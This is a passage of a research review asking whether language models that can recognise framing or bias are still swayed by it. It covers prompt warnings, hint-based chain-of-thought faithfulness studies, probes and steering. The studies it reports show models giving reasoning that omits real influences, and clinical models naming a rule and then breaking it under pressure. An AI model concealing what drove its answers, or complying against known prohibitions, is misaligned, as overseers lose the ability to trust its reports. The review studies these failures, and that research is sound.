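*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) comes close to that last condition. It tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on questions about risky choices. One prompt told them to think as a rational investor. A longer prompt added a summary of prospect theory, including the finding that framing leads people to make inconsistent choices, and ended with "you should avoid making the mistakes described in prospect theory."

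The longer prompt reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%, compared with the rational-investor sentence alone. This result covers three questions about risk, one of which has equivalent gain and loss versions. The rational-investor sentence alone had raised rational answers by 4.3% across the six questions about preferences.

The paper attributes the failure to information overload, but length alone is a doubtful explanation, because another long prompt, which explained how to calculate expected utility in four steps, was merely ineffective. A simpler explanation is that describing how people choose makes models more likely to choose the same way, even when the prompt includes an instruction not to. This would fit Bose's results too, though the models here had clear instructions not to imitate people.

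A warning that does not describe the bias avoids this risk. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to think carefully and use only "the objective facts and expected outcomes". On framing items, the share of answers that matched the model's answer to a neutral version rose from 17.7% to 24.3%. With about 300 answers in each condition, this 6.6-point gain is barely distinguishable from chance. It was also among the largest gains across the 30 biases tested, so a repeat would probably find a smaller one. Across all 30 biases, the instruction lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Accuracy fell most, by 21 points, on hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards.

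### The reminders of 2024

Two studies from 2024 tried short reminders on models that are now old. *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasBuster, a set of prompts about university admissions. In the framing test, the model read a student's profile and was asked either whether it would admit the student or whether it would reject the student. The reminder was "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias." In another condition, the model first rewrote the prompt to remove anything that could bias a reviewer, then answered the new version.

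| Model and prompt | Admitted when asked about admitting | Admitted when asked about rejecting | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 68.5% | 52.0% | 16.5 |
| GPT-3.5, reminder | 55.5% | 52.0% | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten prompt | 43.5% | 51.5% | −8.0 |
| GPT-4, original | 37.5% | 78.0% | −40.5 |
| GPT-4, reminder | 36.0% | 83.0% | −47.0 |
| GPT-4, rewritten prompt | 27.0% | 28.0% | −1.0 |

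The reminder seemed to help GPT-3.5 and did not help GPT-4, the stronger model. The published rates suggest about 200 profiles per wording, so GPT-4's 6.5-point increase could be chance, and even GPT-3.5's improvement is borderline. The two Llama 2 models admitted almost nobody under the original prompts, so they had little gap to reduce.

GPT-4's original gap may come from a tendency to answer "no", which Braun found in other models, rather than from a framing effect in the usual sense. A model with this tendency will reject students when asked whether to admit them and admit them when asked whether to reject them. A general reminder about cognitive bias doesn't alert the model to this tendency.

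Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts nearly eliminated its gap, and only 2.7% of the rewritten prompts still contained the framing words. GPT-4 could therefore find and remove the biased wording when asked to, although a reminder did not stop the same wording from affecting its decisions. This is some of the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model can have a relevant ability and not use it. Removing a frame is more reliable than warning about it, perhaps because the frame is no longer in the prompt when the model makes its decision.

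*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tested reminders that name a specific bias, such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose the better of two texts. The test for the bandwagon effect presented each pair twice, saying once that most people preferred one text and once that most preferred the other. GPT-3.5 followed the supposed majority both times in 52.4% of comparisons without the reminder and 26.0% with it. For GPT-4, the rate fell from 21.4% to 14.2%.

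Asking for reasons also reduced the bandwagon effect, but by less, to 36.8% and 16.5%, so some of the benefit seems to come from the reminder itself and not just from a more considered answer. But the reminder hardly changed order bias, the tendency to choose a text because of its position, and it slightly increased GPT-3.5's preference for longer texts.

One possible reason is that the bandwagon cue is a separate sentence, so a model that knows about it can ignore it, whereas a text's position or length is part of the comparison. If this is right, reminders should work less well for framing, where the slant is often spread through the facts the model has to use. Sumita and colleagues did not test framing. Their method also requires the user to know in advance which bias to name.

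### Warnings in medical tests

In the radiology study, Dietrich and colleagues tested safeguards on ten models. The models answered 400 multiple-choice questions, half with images, first in their original form and then with three kinds of misleading prompt. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the average accuracies.

| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
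|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

With four options, guessing would give 25%. Accuracies well below that mean that the prompts were steering the models towards particular wrong answers.

One safeguard, a "bias audit", was an instruction to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering. It raised accuracy by 5.6% on text questions and 15.8% on questions with images. The other was an example of a misleading prompt that had led to a wrong answer. It raised accuracy by 4.0% on text questions and 24.9% on questions with images. If these are percentage points averaged over the three prompts, the audit recovered about half of the lost accuracy on text questions and over a third on questions with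 images.

The audit is a fairly good test of whether a model can use its own detection, because the models had to find the cues themselves. But it also told them to ignore the cues, much like the detect-first prompt for spin. Recording which cues each model identified would show whether its accuracy recovered mainly on the questions where it found them. The misleading prompts also go beyond framing, since an expert-sounding statement gives the model a reason to change its answer.

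Slanted accounts from patients are closer to framing. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play patients convinced of a wrong diagnosis. These patients stressed the symptoms that supported it and played down the rest, without leaving out relevant facts. Across 1,273 cases, six models were 7 to 39 points less accurate with these patients than with neutral ones.

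Zuo and colleagues tested a safeguard prompt that instructed models to look for bias by separating the patient's opinions from clinical facts. They report that this prompt and two others brought only limited and inconsistent improvements. This fits the idea that warnings work less well when the whole account is slanted. The models may also have already known that the patient was giving an opinion, in which case the instruction added little.

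Passing the finished conversation to a different model, o1-mini, for the diagnosis worked much better, with gains of about 10 to 39 points for most of the six. Because o1-mini read the same slanted account, the gains did not come from a more neutral text. It may have been better at medical reasoning.

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* found that three safeguards improved accuracy on biased exam questions without fully restoring it. In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (2025), the model identifies the bias in a prompt, analyses it and rewrites the prompt, repeating the process if necessary. This method was more accurate on average than earlier ones in finance, healthcare and law. Like BiasBuster's rewriting, it changes the text the model answers, so its success doesn't show that awareness of the bias alone would have been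 enough.

### Asking "could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked GPT-4o "Could you be wrong?" after it had answered, whereas the prompts described so far come before the answer. In one example, GPT-4o had to assign each word in a list to "Sara" or "John". It gave Sara the words about home and family and John the words about work. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. Hills ran each example more than ten times, with similar results, and saw comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

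This resembles self-attribution because the model identified a bias in its own answer without a hint about which bias to look for. But the model could have found the stereotype by reading the finished list as if someone else had written it. It couldn't detect a frame's effect on a single rating this way, because the rating alone doesn't show that effect.

Hills gives no effect sizes and did not test framing. The question is also leading, so a model might answer "yes" whether or not it was biased. A proper test would include the same question after answers that the frame had shifted and after answers that it had not, and compare how often the model attributed its answer to the wording. It would also include a request for a new answer, because in the word example the model only offered to revise its list.

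### Warnings and double frames in people

Warnings don't reliably protect people either. Echterhoff and colleagues cite research in which people were less biased after learning about a bias, but Huang and colleagues cite reviews showing that anchoring persists even after people are warned about it. More specific exercises can help. Hills describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people considered how their first estimate might be wrong and then made a second. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as combining the first with an ordinary second guess.

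Seeing both frames gives a person more information than a warning does, because it shows exactly what changed. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that framing effects were unrelated to cognitive ability when each person saw only one version. They argue that people who see one version have little reason to suspect a problem, however able they are. When people answer both versions, the pairing hints that the answers should agree, and more able people tend to be more consistent. This hint is not always enough. Kahneman and Tversky saw people reread both versions of the disease problem and still want to answer them differently.

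Language models can fail in the same way. One question in *Behavioral Economics of AI* puts both frames in a single prompt. In the first scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the inconsistent, human-like pair of answers every time, while Llama 3 70B was always consistent. However, the prompt instructed the models to treat the scenarios as completely separate, which discouraged them from comparing the two.

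One of BiasBuster's prompts showed the model an example of the same student under both wordings and asked for the same decision each time. The gap between the two wordings shrank from 16.5 to 9.5 points for GPT-3.5 but stayed at about 41 for GPT-4. Even with both frames in its prompt and the rule that they should not matter, GPT-4 did not apply that rule to the next student.

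## Whether models mention the frame in their own reasoning

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model that a text might be slanted, so the model would have to mention the slant while doing another task (spontaneous detection) or recognise that the slant had changed its answer (self-attribution). Either could appear in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. Most of what they know about faithfulness comes from experiments with hints, which are easier to study than frames.

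### The hint experiment

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers keep only these cases and count how often the written reasoning mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered answer options to favour a particular choice. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that choice and gave plausible reasons for it, but never mentioned the reordering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did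 so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with the same kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it changed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, 89.9%, and Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest, 39.7%. Model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. These differences make the rates hard to compare between studies.

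They also depend heavily on what counts as an admission. Young scored the same reasoning with two methods. One had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint towards the wrong answer | Reasoning depends on the hint, according to Claude | Phrase match or panel |
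|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labels it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is clearest for the professor's opinion. Almost all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude classified only about half of it as openly relying on the opinion. The rest presumably mentioned the opinion and then argued for the same answer on other grounds. This resembles a model noticing a frame unprompted but not saying that the frame influenced it. However, Young did not check either method against human judgements, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

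Some of the switches counted as unadmitted influence may have happened by chance, in which case the model had no influence to mention in its reasoning. Just moving the hinted option to first place produced 186 switches. If all of these were chance changes, a similar number would make up over a quarter of the 650 switches attributed to the model's supposed earlier answer.

Models acknowledge the hint even less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but short answers may omit it simply because they omit most of the reasoning.

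### What the hint experiment leaves out

The hint experiment discards the answers that the hint didn't change, so it doesn't show whether noticing a hint protects a model. Suppose a hint changes 30 of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 21 of those 30. The published rate would be 70%, however often the reasoning mentions the hint in the 70 unchanged answers. If the reasoning mentions it in 49 of those 70, the model switches 30% of the time whether or not it mentions the hint. If the reasoning mentions it in all 70, the model switches in 23% of the cases where it mentions the hint and in every case where it doesn't.

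Comparing models also gives no sign that acknowledging hints protects against their influence. In Young's data, the four models most influenced by hints acknowledged them 70% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the four least influenced. With so few models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Reasoning may also protect a model without any mention of the cue. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested models with a user's remark, "I think the answer is X." Reasoning before answering cut how often the final training stage of Tulu, an open model, followed the suggestion on arithmetic questions from 90% to 1%. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 96% to 65%. Working out a sum gives the model its own answer to compare with the suggestion, but reasoning about a poorly recalled fact helps less. A keyword search for mentions of the suggestion covered 109 knowledge answers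 in which Tulu or a second model, OLMo-2, followed it after reasoning. The search flagged only two, and neither referred to the suggestion.

### When the cue is a frame

A frame is harder to name than a hint, because a hint is usually a separate remark, while a frame is often part of the evidence. If a model assessing the hospital memo writes that nine in ten patients recover, it is both using a relevant fact and repeating the frame, so the sentence doesn't show whether the model noticed the slant. A frame's effect is also harder to establish. A switch to the hinted option is fairly good evidence that a hint had an effect, but a single rating doesn't show whether a frame did.

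Models may also be less likely to mention a frame because it looks like ordinary information. In Young's experiment, models more often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules than hints that involved social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models mainly acknowledge what looks improper, they will probably acknowledge a one-sided but accurate statistic less often than a stolen answer key.

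The closest test of this idea used cues about the user's preferences. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. An explicit cue summarised the user's preference, and an implicit cue was raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, and they measured how often this happened.

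All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue was implicit. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the gap. When Gema and colleagues directly asked 11 of the models which side the material pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time. The gap was still 13 to 14 percentage points after adjusting for how clear the models found each cue. These models could therefore usually tell which side the material favored when asked, but they often left this out when explaining their answers.

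Asking the models for that account did not reliably produce it. One prompt instructed them to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. With this prompt, the average gap in unstated tailoring between implicit and explicit cues in the user's message rose from 4.8 to 8.7 points. Seeing the reasoning also gave an outside monitor little help. GPT-5.6 Luna identified tailored answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 when given both the answer and the reasoning, at most 0.02 higher than with the answer alone.

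These results probably overstate how much influence the models left unmentioned. Each question appeared with both preferences, so a model with a fixed opinion would match the user's preference about half the time by coincidence. Answers matched in 43% to 58% of cases. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but this can't remove every coincidental match. If implicit cues had less influence, more of their matches would be coincidental, which could explain part of the gap.

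Paired versions of a text avoid this problem because they measure the effect directly. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for influences that models don't cite in their reasoning. They tested seven models on applications for jobs, loans and university admission. The search uses a model to generate features that might affect a decision and to edit each application to add or remove them. It then selects features that change decisions but are cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. It found several, including the formality of an applicant's writing.

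In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, describing the same debts as outweighed by good credit. The model had framed the figures itself, and the reasoning in either decision would seem plausible to someone who read only that one.

Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. But the published effect and p-value imply that roughly 220 decisions changed in favour of the minority religion and 130 against, so many of the changes were probably random. The 12.4% therefore understates how often the reasoning cited religion when religion affected the decision. The search also drops features that models cite often, so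 it shows that uncited influences exist but not how common they are.

### Reasoning that names the problem and follows it anyway

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by naming a problem correctly and then answering as if it hadn't. Models in Yu and colleagues' study acknowledged contradictions in documents and still gave dangerous advice.

*Cannot, Should Not, Did Anyway* tests this with 221 clinical scenarios in which a model should refuse to answer. Some lack the information needed for an answer, and others involve something that ethics or professional rules prohibit. For each scenario, the benchmark varies only how forceful the surrounding instructions are. With little pressure, ten frontier models recognised almost all the problems. When the instructions presented compliance as an institutional demand, most models complied in cases they had previously refused. Some did so without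 comment, while others named the rule they were breaking and then answered, a pattern the paper calls "rationalized compliance".

This is direct evidence that a model can state a problem and still not act on it, but it is less clearly evidence about framing. An order from a hospital gives the model a new reason to comply, even if a bad one, so a model that obeys may still have understood the situation. The scenarios with missing information are a better comparison, because no order can supply a missing test result. Performance fell about 20 percentage points less on these than on the prohibited requests, which suggests that part of the failure was deference to authority.

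In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested whether models follow an instruction or a conflicting pattern in the conversation. They told models to answer every question with a fixed phrase, such as "USA", and then inserted up to 50 earlier replies in which the model appeared to have answered "EU" instead. Across 13 models, the next answer followed these fixed-phrase instructions only 27% of the time.

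Hermes-4 70B followed these instructions 68% of the time with reasoning, compared with 2% without it. But in one published example, the model's reasoning correctly identified the earlier replies as mistakes and concluded that the response should be "USA", yet the model answered "EU". In another, the model had to translate into Russian after a series of French translations. Its reasoning noted the conflict but concluded that the user must have meant French, and the model answered in French.

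In the Russian example, noticing the conflict led the model to a poor interpretation, which better judgement might have fixed. In the "USA" example, the model's interpretation was right but its answer was still wrong. Camassa and Shiller don't report how often either happened, so these examples show only that correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a matching answer. A repeated word may also be easier to copy by accident than a slanted judgement.

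### Predicting one's own susceptibility

Camassa and Shiller also asked the models to predict, just before answering, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average, but always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. On average, the models predicted that they would follow the instruction in 14.3% of trials, so they underestimated how often they would resist the pattern.

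| Model | Predicted it would follow the instruction | Did so after predicting | Did so when not asked to predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23% | 23% | 26% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 58% | 49% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 41% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 22% | 33% | 10% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 93% | 99% | 21% |

Making a prediction also changed what some models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time when it wasn't asked for a prediction and 14% after making one. The 90% accuracy of its predictions may partly reflect a tendency to do what it had just said it would. Asking for the prediction in a separate conversation and comparing it with the model's ordinary behaviour would be a better test.

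Llama 3.3 70B's mistake is understandable because the conversation contained many examples of it apparently ignoring the instruction. It may have predicted its next answer from those examples, as an outside observer would. A model responding to a frame normally has no such examples to use, so good predictions in this experiment would not show that a model can tell when a frame has affected it.

### Errors in the model's own words

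A model might also miss its own bias because it examines its own words less critically than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested a simpler version of this idea by inserting the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the mistake was that 1 + 1 is 3. The measure of the difference is:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

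A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models without extended reasoning averaged 64.5%. They could evidently recognise many of these errors, but often didn't correct them in their own replies.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank this blind spot by 89.3% on average, and models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it, while examples of extended reasoning often do. Training one model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

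The 64.5% figure applies to errors that the researcher inserted. When Tsui presented models' real, uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most of the rest may have been beyond the models' knowledge. The benchmark also compares continuing a reply with starting a new one, so it can't isolate the effect of authorship, as Tsui acknowledges. The main experiment doesn't show whether a model would be lenient when a user asks it to check its previous answer, since the error is then the model's own but the model starts a new reply.

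*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stereotypes models endorse with those they follow. It had models match names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", then asked whether they agreed with the corresponding stereotypes. The models mostly rejected stereotypes that their own matches had followed. Some of this gap comes from the design, because the matching task forced a choice while the second task allowed a neutral answer. The second task also didn't show the models their earlier matches, so it measured their stated attitudes rather than whether they recognised their own bias.

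### The human bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross found in 2002 that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average person, and named this the bias blind spot. One explanation is that people look for bias in their own thoughts, where it leaves little trace, but judge others by their behaviour. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that more cognitively able people did not have a smaller blind spot, and that people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases. The second finding is close to the claim that detection and susceptibility are independent.

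The parallel with language models is only partial. The models in the hint and loan experiments also gave plausible reasons that left out a real influence, so a model that searched its own reasoning for signs of bias could miss it for much the same reason people do. But the human effect is a difference between how people rate themselves and others, and none of these experiments collected both ratings from models. Tsui's blind spot is about correcting visible mistakes, and it largely disappears in reasoning models. Camassa and Shiller's models made the opposite error from people, predicting that they would be more susceptible than they were.

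A direct test would be to ask a model how far a frame would move its own rating and another model's, then measure both shifts. If models consistently underestimated their own shift more than the other model's, they would have a bias blind spot like the one seen in people.

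## Why a model might recognise a frame and still follow it

Models can often point out a slant when asked and still be influenced by it. At least four explanations fit this pattern, and each leads to a different prediction. The table applies them to the hospital memo. The model gave an 8 to the version that stated the recovery rate and a 5 to the version that stated the complication rate.

| Explanation | What happens with the memo | Prediction |
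|---|---|---|
| No check unless asked | The model rates the operation without ever checking the wording for slant | Asking about slant first should shrink the shift |
| Outweighed | The model registers the slant, but other pressures, such as a habit of going along with the user, count for more | Asking first should help little |
| Separate computations | The computations that label a text as slanted have little effect on the ones that produce the rating | Training the model to detect slant should leave the shift unchanged, and the reverse |
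| Wording as evidence | The model treats the manager's choice of words as a clue to what the manager knows or wants | Saying that the wording was chosen at random should shrink the shift |

More than one explanation could apply to the same model. Asking models about spin first reduced its effect in medical abstracts, but it helped poor detectors about as much as good ones, so the benefit may come from general caution.

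Asking a model afterwards also doesn't establish whether it noticed the manipulation when it answered. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), a prompt asks for 15 + 27 and includes a tag giving the answer as 40. The model answers 40 without mentioning the tag, then admits, when asked, that it noticed it. The paper treats such admissions as proof that the model saw the hint and chose not to report it. But the tag is still in the conversation when the model is asked about it, so the model could be noticing it for the first time.

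The framing studies described so far did not test the prediction about training. None of them trained a model to detect slant and then measured how much framing influenced it, or trained a model to answer consistently and then measured how well it detected slant.

If models treat wording as evidence and use it to fill in missing information, supplying that information should reduce the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. It let models read up to seven information cards before choosing between a safe and a risky option. In most models, the gap in choices between gain and loss wordings was smaller with the cards, but it rarely fell within the 10-point threshold set in advance. In two models, the gap was larger when they could read more cards. The cards may also have helped just by surrounding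 the frame with other text.

A more direct test would add a note saying that a coin toss decided which sentence the memo used. Because any such note draws attention to the wording, another version should say that the manager chose the sentence personally. Only the coin toss makes the wording useless as a clue, so if the model is using the wording that way, the shift should be smaller with the coin-toss note than with the other one.

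### What probes and steering can show

The first two explanations differ in what happens inside the model before anyone asks it about slant. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, which we call the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier trained on this activity. If it can tell slanted texts from neutral ones that it has not seen before, the activity contains information about slant.

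A model may have a pattern in its activity for "slanted" without using it. Steering can test this by adding or subtracting the pattern. If strengthening it changes the model's ratings, and adding random patterns of the same size does not, the model probably uses something in that pattern.

A model that reliably gives 8 after one memo and 5 after the other must represent the two memos differently, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. A probe that can distinguish them therefore shows only that the model has processed the words. To show that the model recognises slant, the probe would have to work on new topics and on frames that push in either direction.

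A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on the number of examples, the share of them that contain the relevant signal, and the shape of the model's representations. A low score may mean that the probe was too weak to find information that was there.

### CogBias: probes that may have read the instructions

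Huang and colleagues' CogBias study probed the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The first probes were trained to distinguish ordinary prompts from prompts that also told the model to rely on objective facts. They were over 99% accurate, even at the earliest layer, where the model has done little more than process individual words. The researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the added instruction.

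Huang and colleagues then gave both versions a passage about mental shortcuts. One passage on judgement said that these shortcuts "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and the other that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". They took the new probes' average accuracy of 97.8% as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

The probes may still have been recognising which passage was in the prompt, since they never had to separate biased answers from unbiased ones. Accuracy on the judgement items, which include the framing items, averaged 99.8% across layers. It must have been high in the early layers too, which was the warning sign in the first experiment.

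Steering gives no better evidence that the models used this information. Subtracting the learned patterns reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but subtracting random patterns reduced it about as much. In one comparison on judgement items, the bias score fell by 0.121 with Llama's learned pattern and by 0.111 with random ones. For Qwen, the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. The difference between learned and random patterns was not significant in any of the eight comparisons, which covered four types of bias in each model.

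Disrupting a model can also lower its bias score by making it less capable in general. In an early test, strong steering eliminated the measured bias, but much weaker steering cut accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to below 10%. CogBias reports almost no loss of ability for Llama, but only at a far weaker setting, where the bias score fell by just 0.05 to 0.09. It therefore shows that the models contained information about the guidance, but not that they used it.

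### FRAGILE: frames that change decisions

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark of legal, medical and moral decisions. Each scenario has a base version and versions framed to favour the option the model originally rejected. One kind of frame describes the scenario in terms of a value such as security, another stresses short-term or long-term consequences, and a third uses vivid language. Hwang and colleagues also tested ordinary paraphrases, because a nearly undecided model may change its answer after any rewording.

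The main tests used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the share for paraphrases in brackets.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time horizon | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid language | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

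Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase, while value-laden narration roughly doubled the rate of changed decisions. But some of the frames also changed the content of the scenario. One version of a scenario about sacrificing a child to prevent a disaster adds that "the weight of this existential threat is now undeniable". Another changes a community's "immediate needs" to "enduring needs", which describes a different use of the money.

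Stressing the time horizon had its largest effects in medical triage, where it changed 55% to 79% of decisions. Words such as "immediately" normally indicate how urgently a patient needs help, so a model that responds to them may be treating the wording as evidence.

Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the frames took effect. This method converts the activity at an intermediate layer into the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. Cases where the decision changed looked much like the others until the last few layers. This suggests that frames act late, but the lens is also more accurate at late layers, and changed and unchanged decisions have to differ by the end. In Mistral, words such as "immediate" and "instantly" appeared in the lens's output under the time frames. This shows that the content of the frame was present, but it doesn't show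 that the model had recognised it as a slant.

Hwang and colleagues then tried to make decisions more stable with VALIGN, a method that requires no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They instruct the model to step back from the presentation and "let your core values guide your judgment". They also add a pattern taken from the model's activity when it is asked about its values, and remove the four patterns that differ most between versions with different time frames or levels of vividness.

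| Decisions changed, all frames | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| General instruction about values only | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Full VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

For Qwen, a general instruction about values in the system prompt accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For Llama, changing the internal activity helped considerably more than the instruction did. Adding random noise instead raised the rate to about 36% in all three models, so not just any disturbance helps. This is fairly good evidence that Llama's decisions depended on some of the activity that VALIGN altered. But removing the differences between two versions should make the answers more alike whether or not the model recognises the frame.

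Steadier decisions were sometimes less accurate. On dilemmas about conflicting roles, VALIGN reduced Mistral's accuracy under value-laden narration by 18.8 points, to 42.1%, but raised Qwen's accuracy under time frames by 16.5 points.

When a prompt asked for objective evaluation, 51% to 53% of decisions changed, but this is poor evidence that asking for objectivity makes models more susceptible to framing. In a choice between two options, unrelated answers would differ about as often, and Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts often shifted the base answers themselves.

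FRAGILE never asked the tested models whether a text was slanted. Hwang and colleagues instead had a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, check the texts. It rated the intended frames as easy to notice, with averages of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, but it had been told which frame to look for.

### "Latent Introspection": the question changes the report

A model may also contain information that it doesn't report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested this in *Latent Introspection* (2026), mainly on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added a pattern for a concept, such as death or programming, to the model's internal activity while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

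Before the model read a document explaining how such detection could work, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Afterwards, the probabilities were 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The signal detection measure d′ rose from about 0.1 to 2.1, while the criterion fell from about 2.8 to 1.3. The document therefore made the model better at distinguishing the two cases as well as more willing to say "yes".

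A vaguer question, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?", worked better than the direct one. Accuracy on the vaguer question was 68% without any document and 84% after meaningless filler text. Accuracy on the direct question was 50% without a document, the same as guessing, and 70% with the explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same explanation reduced accuracy on the direct question from 75% to 38%.

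The logit lens showed that the signal for "yes" was strongest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then weakened sharply before the output. The model's internal activity also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected, although the model never identified cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not alter the late layers to test whether they suppress the report, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

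The injection changed the model's answers, so the model must have used some trace of it, but it may not have recognised the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that hints helped models more with naming an injected concept than with detecting an injection. It suggests that models first detect that something is unusual and then infer what it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested whether models can tell an internal injection from a manipulation of the text. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, models can't do so reliably.

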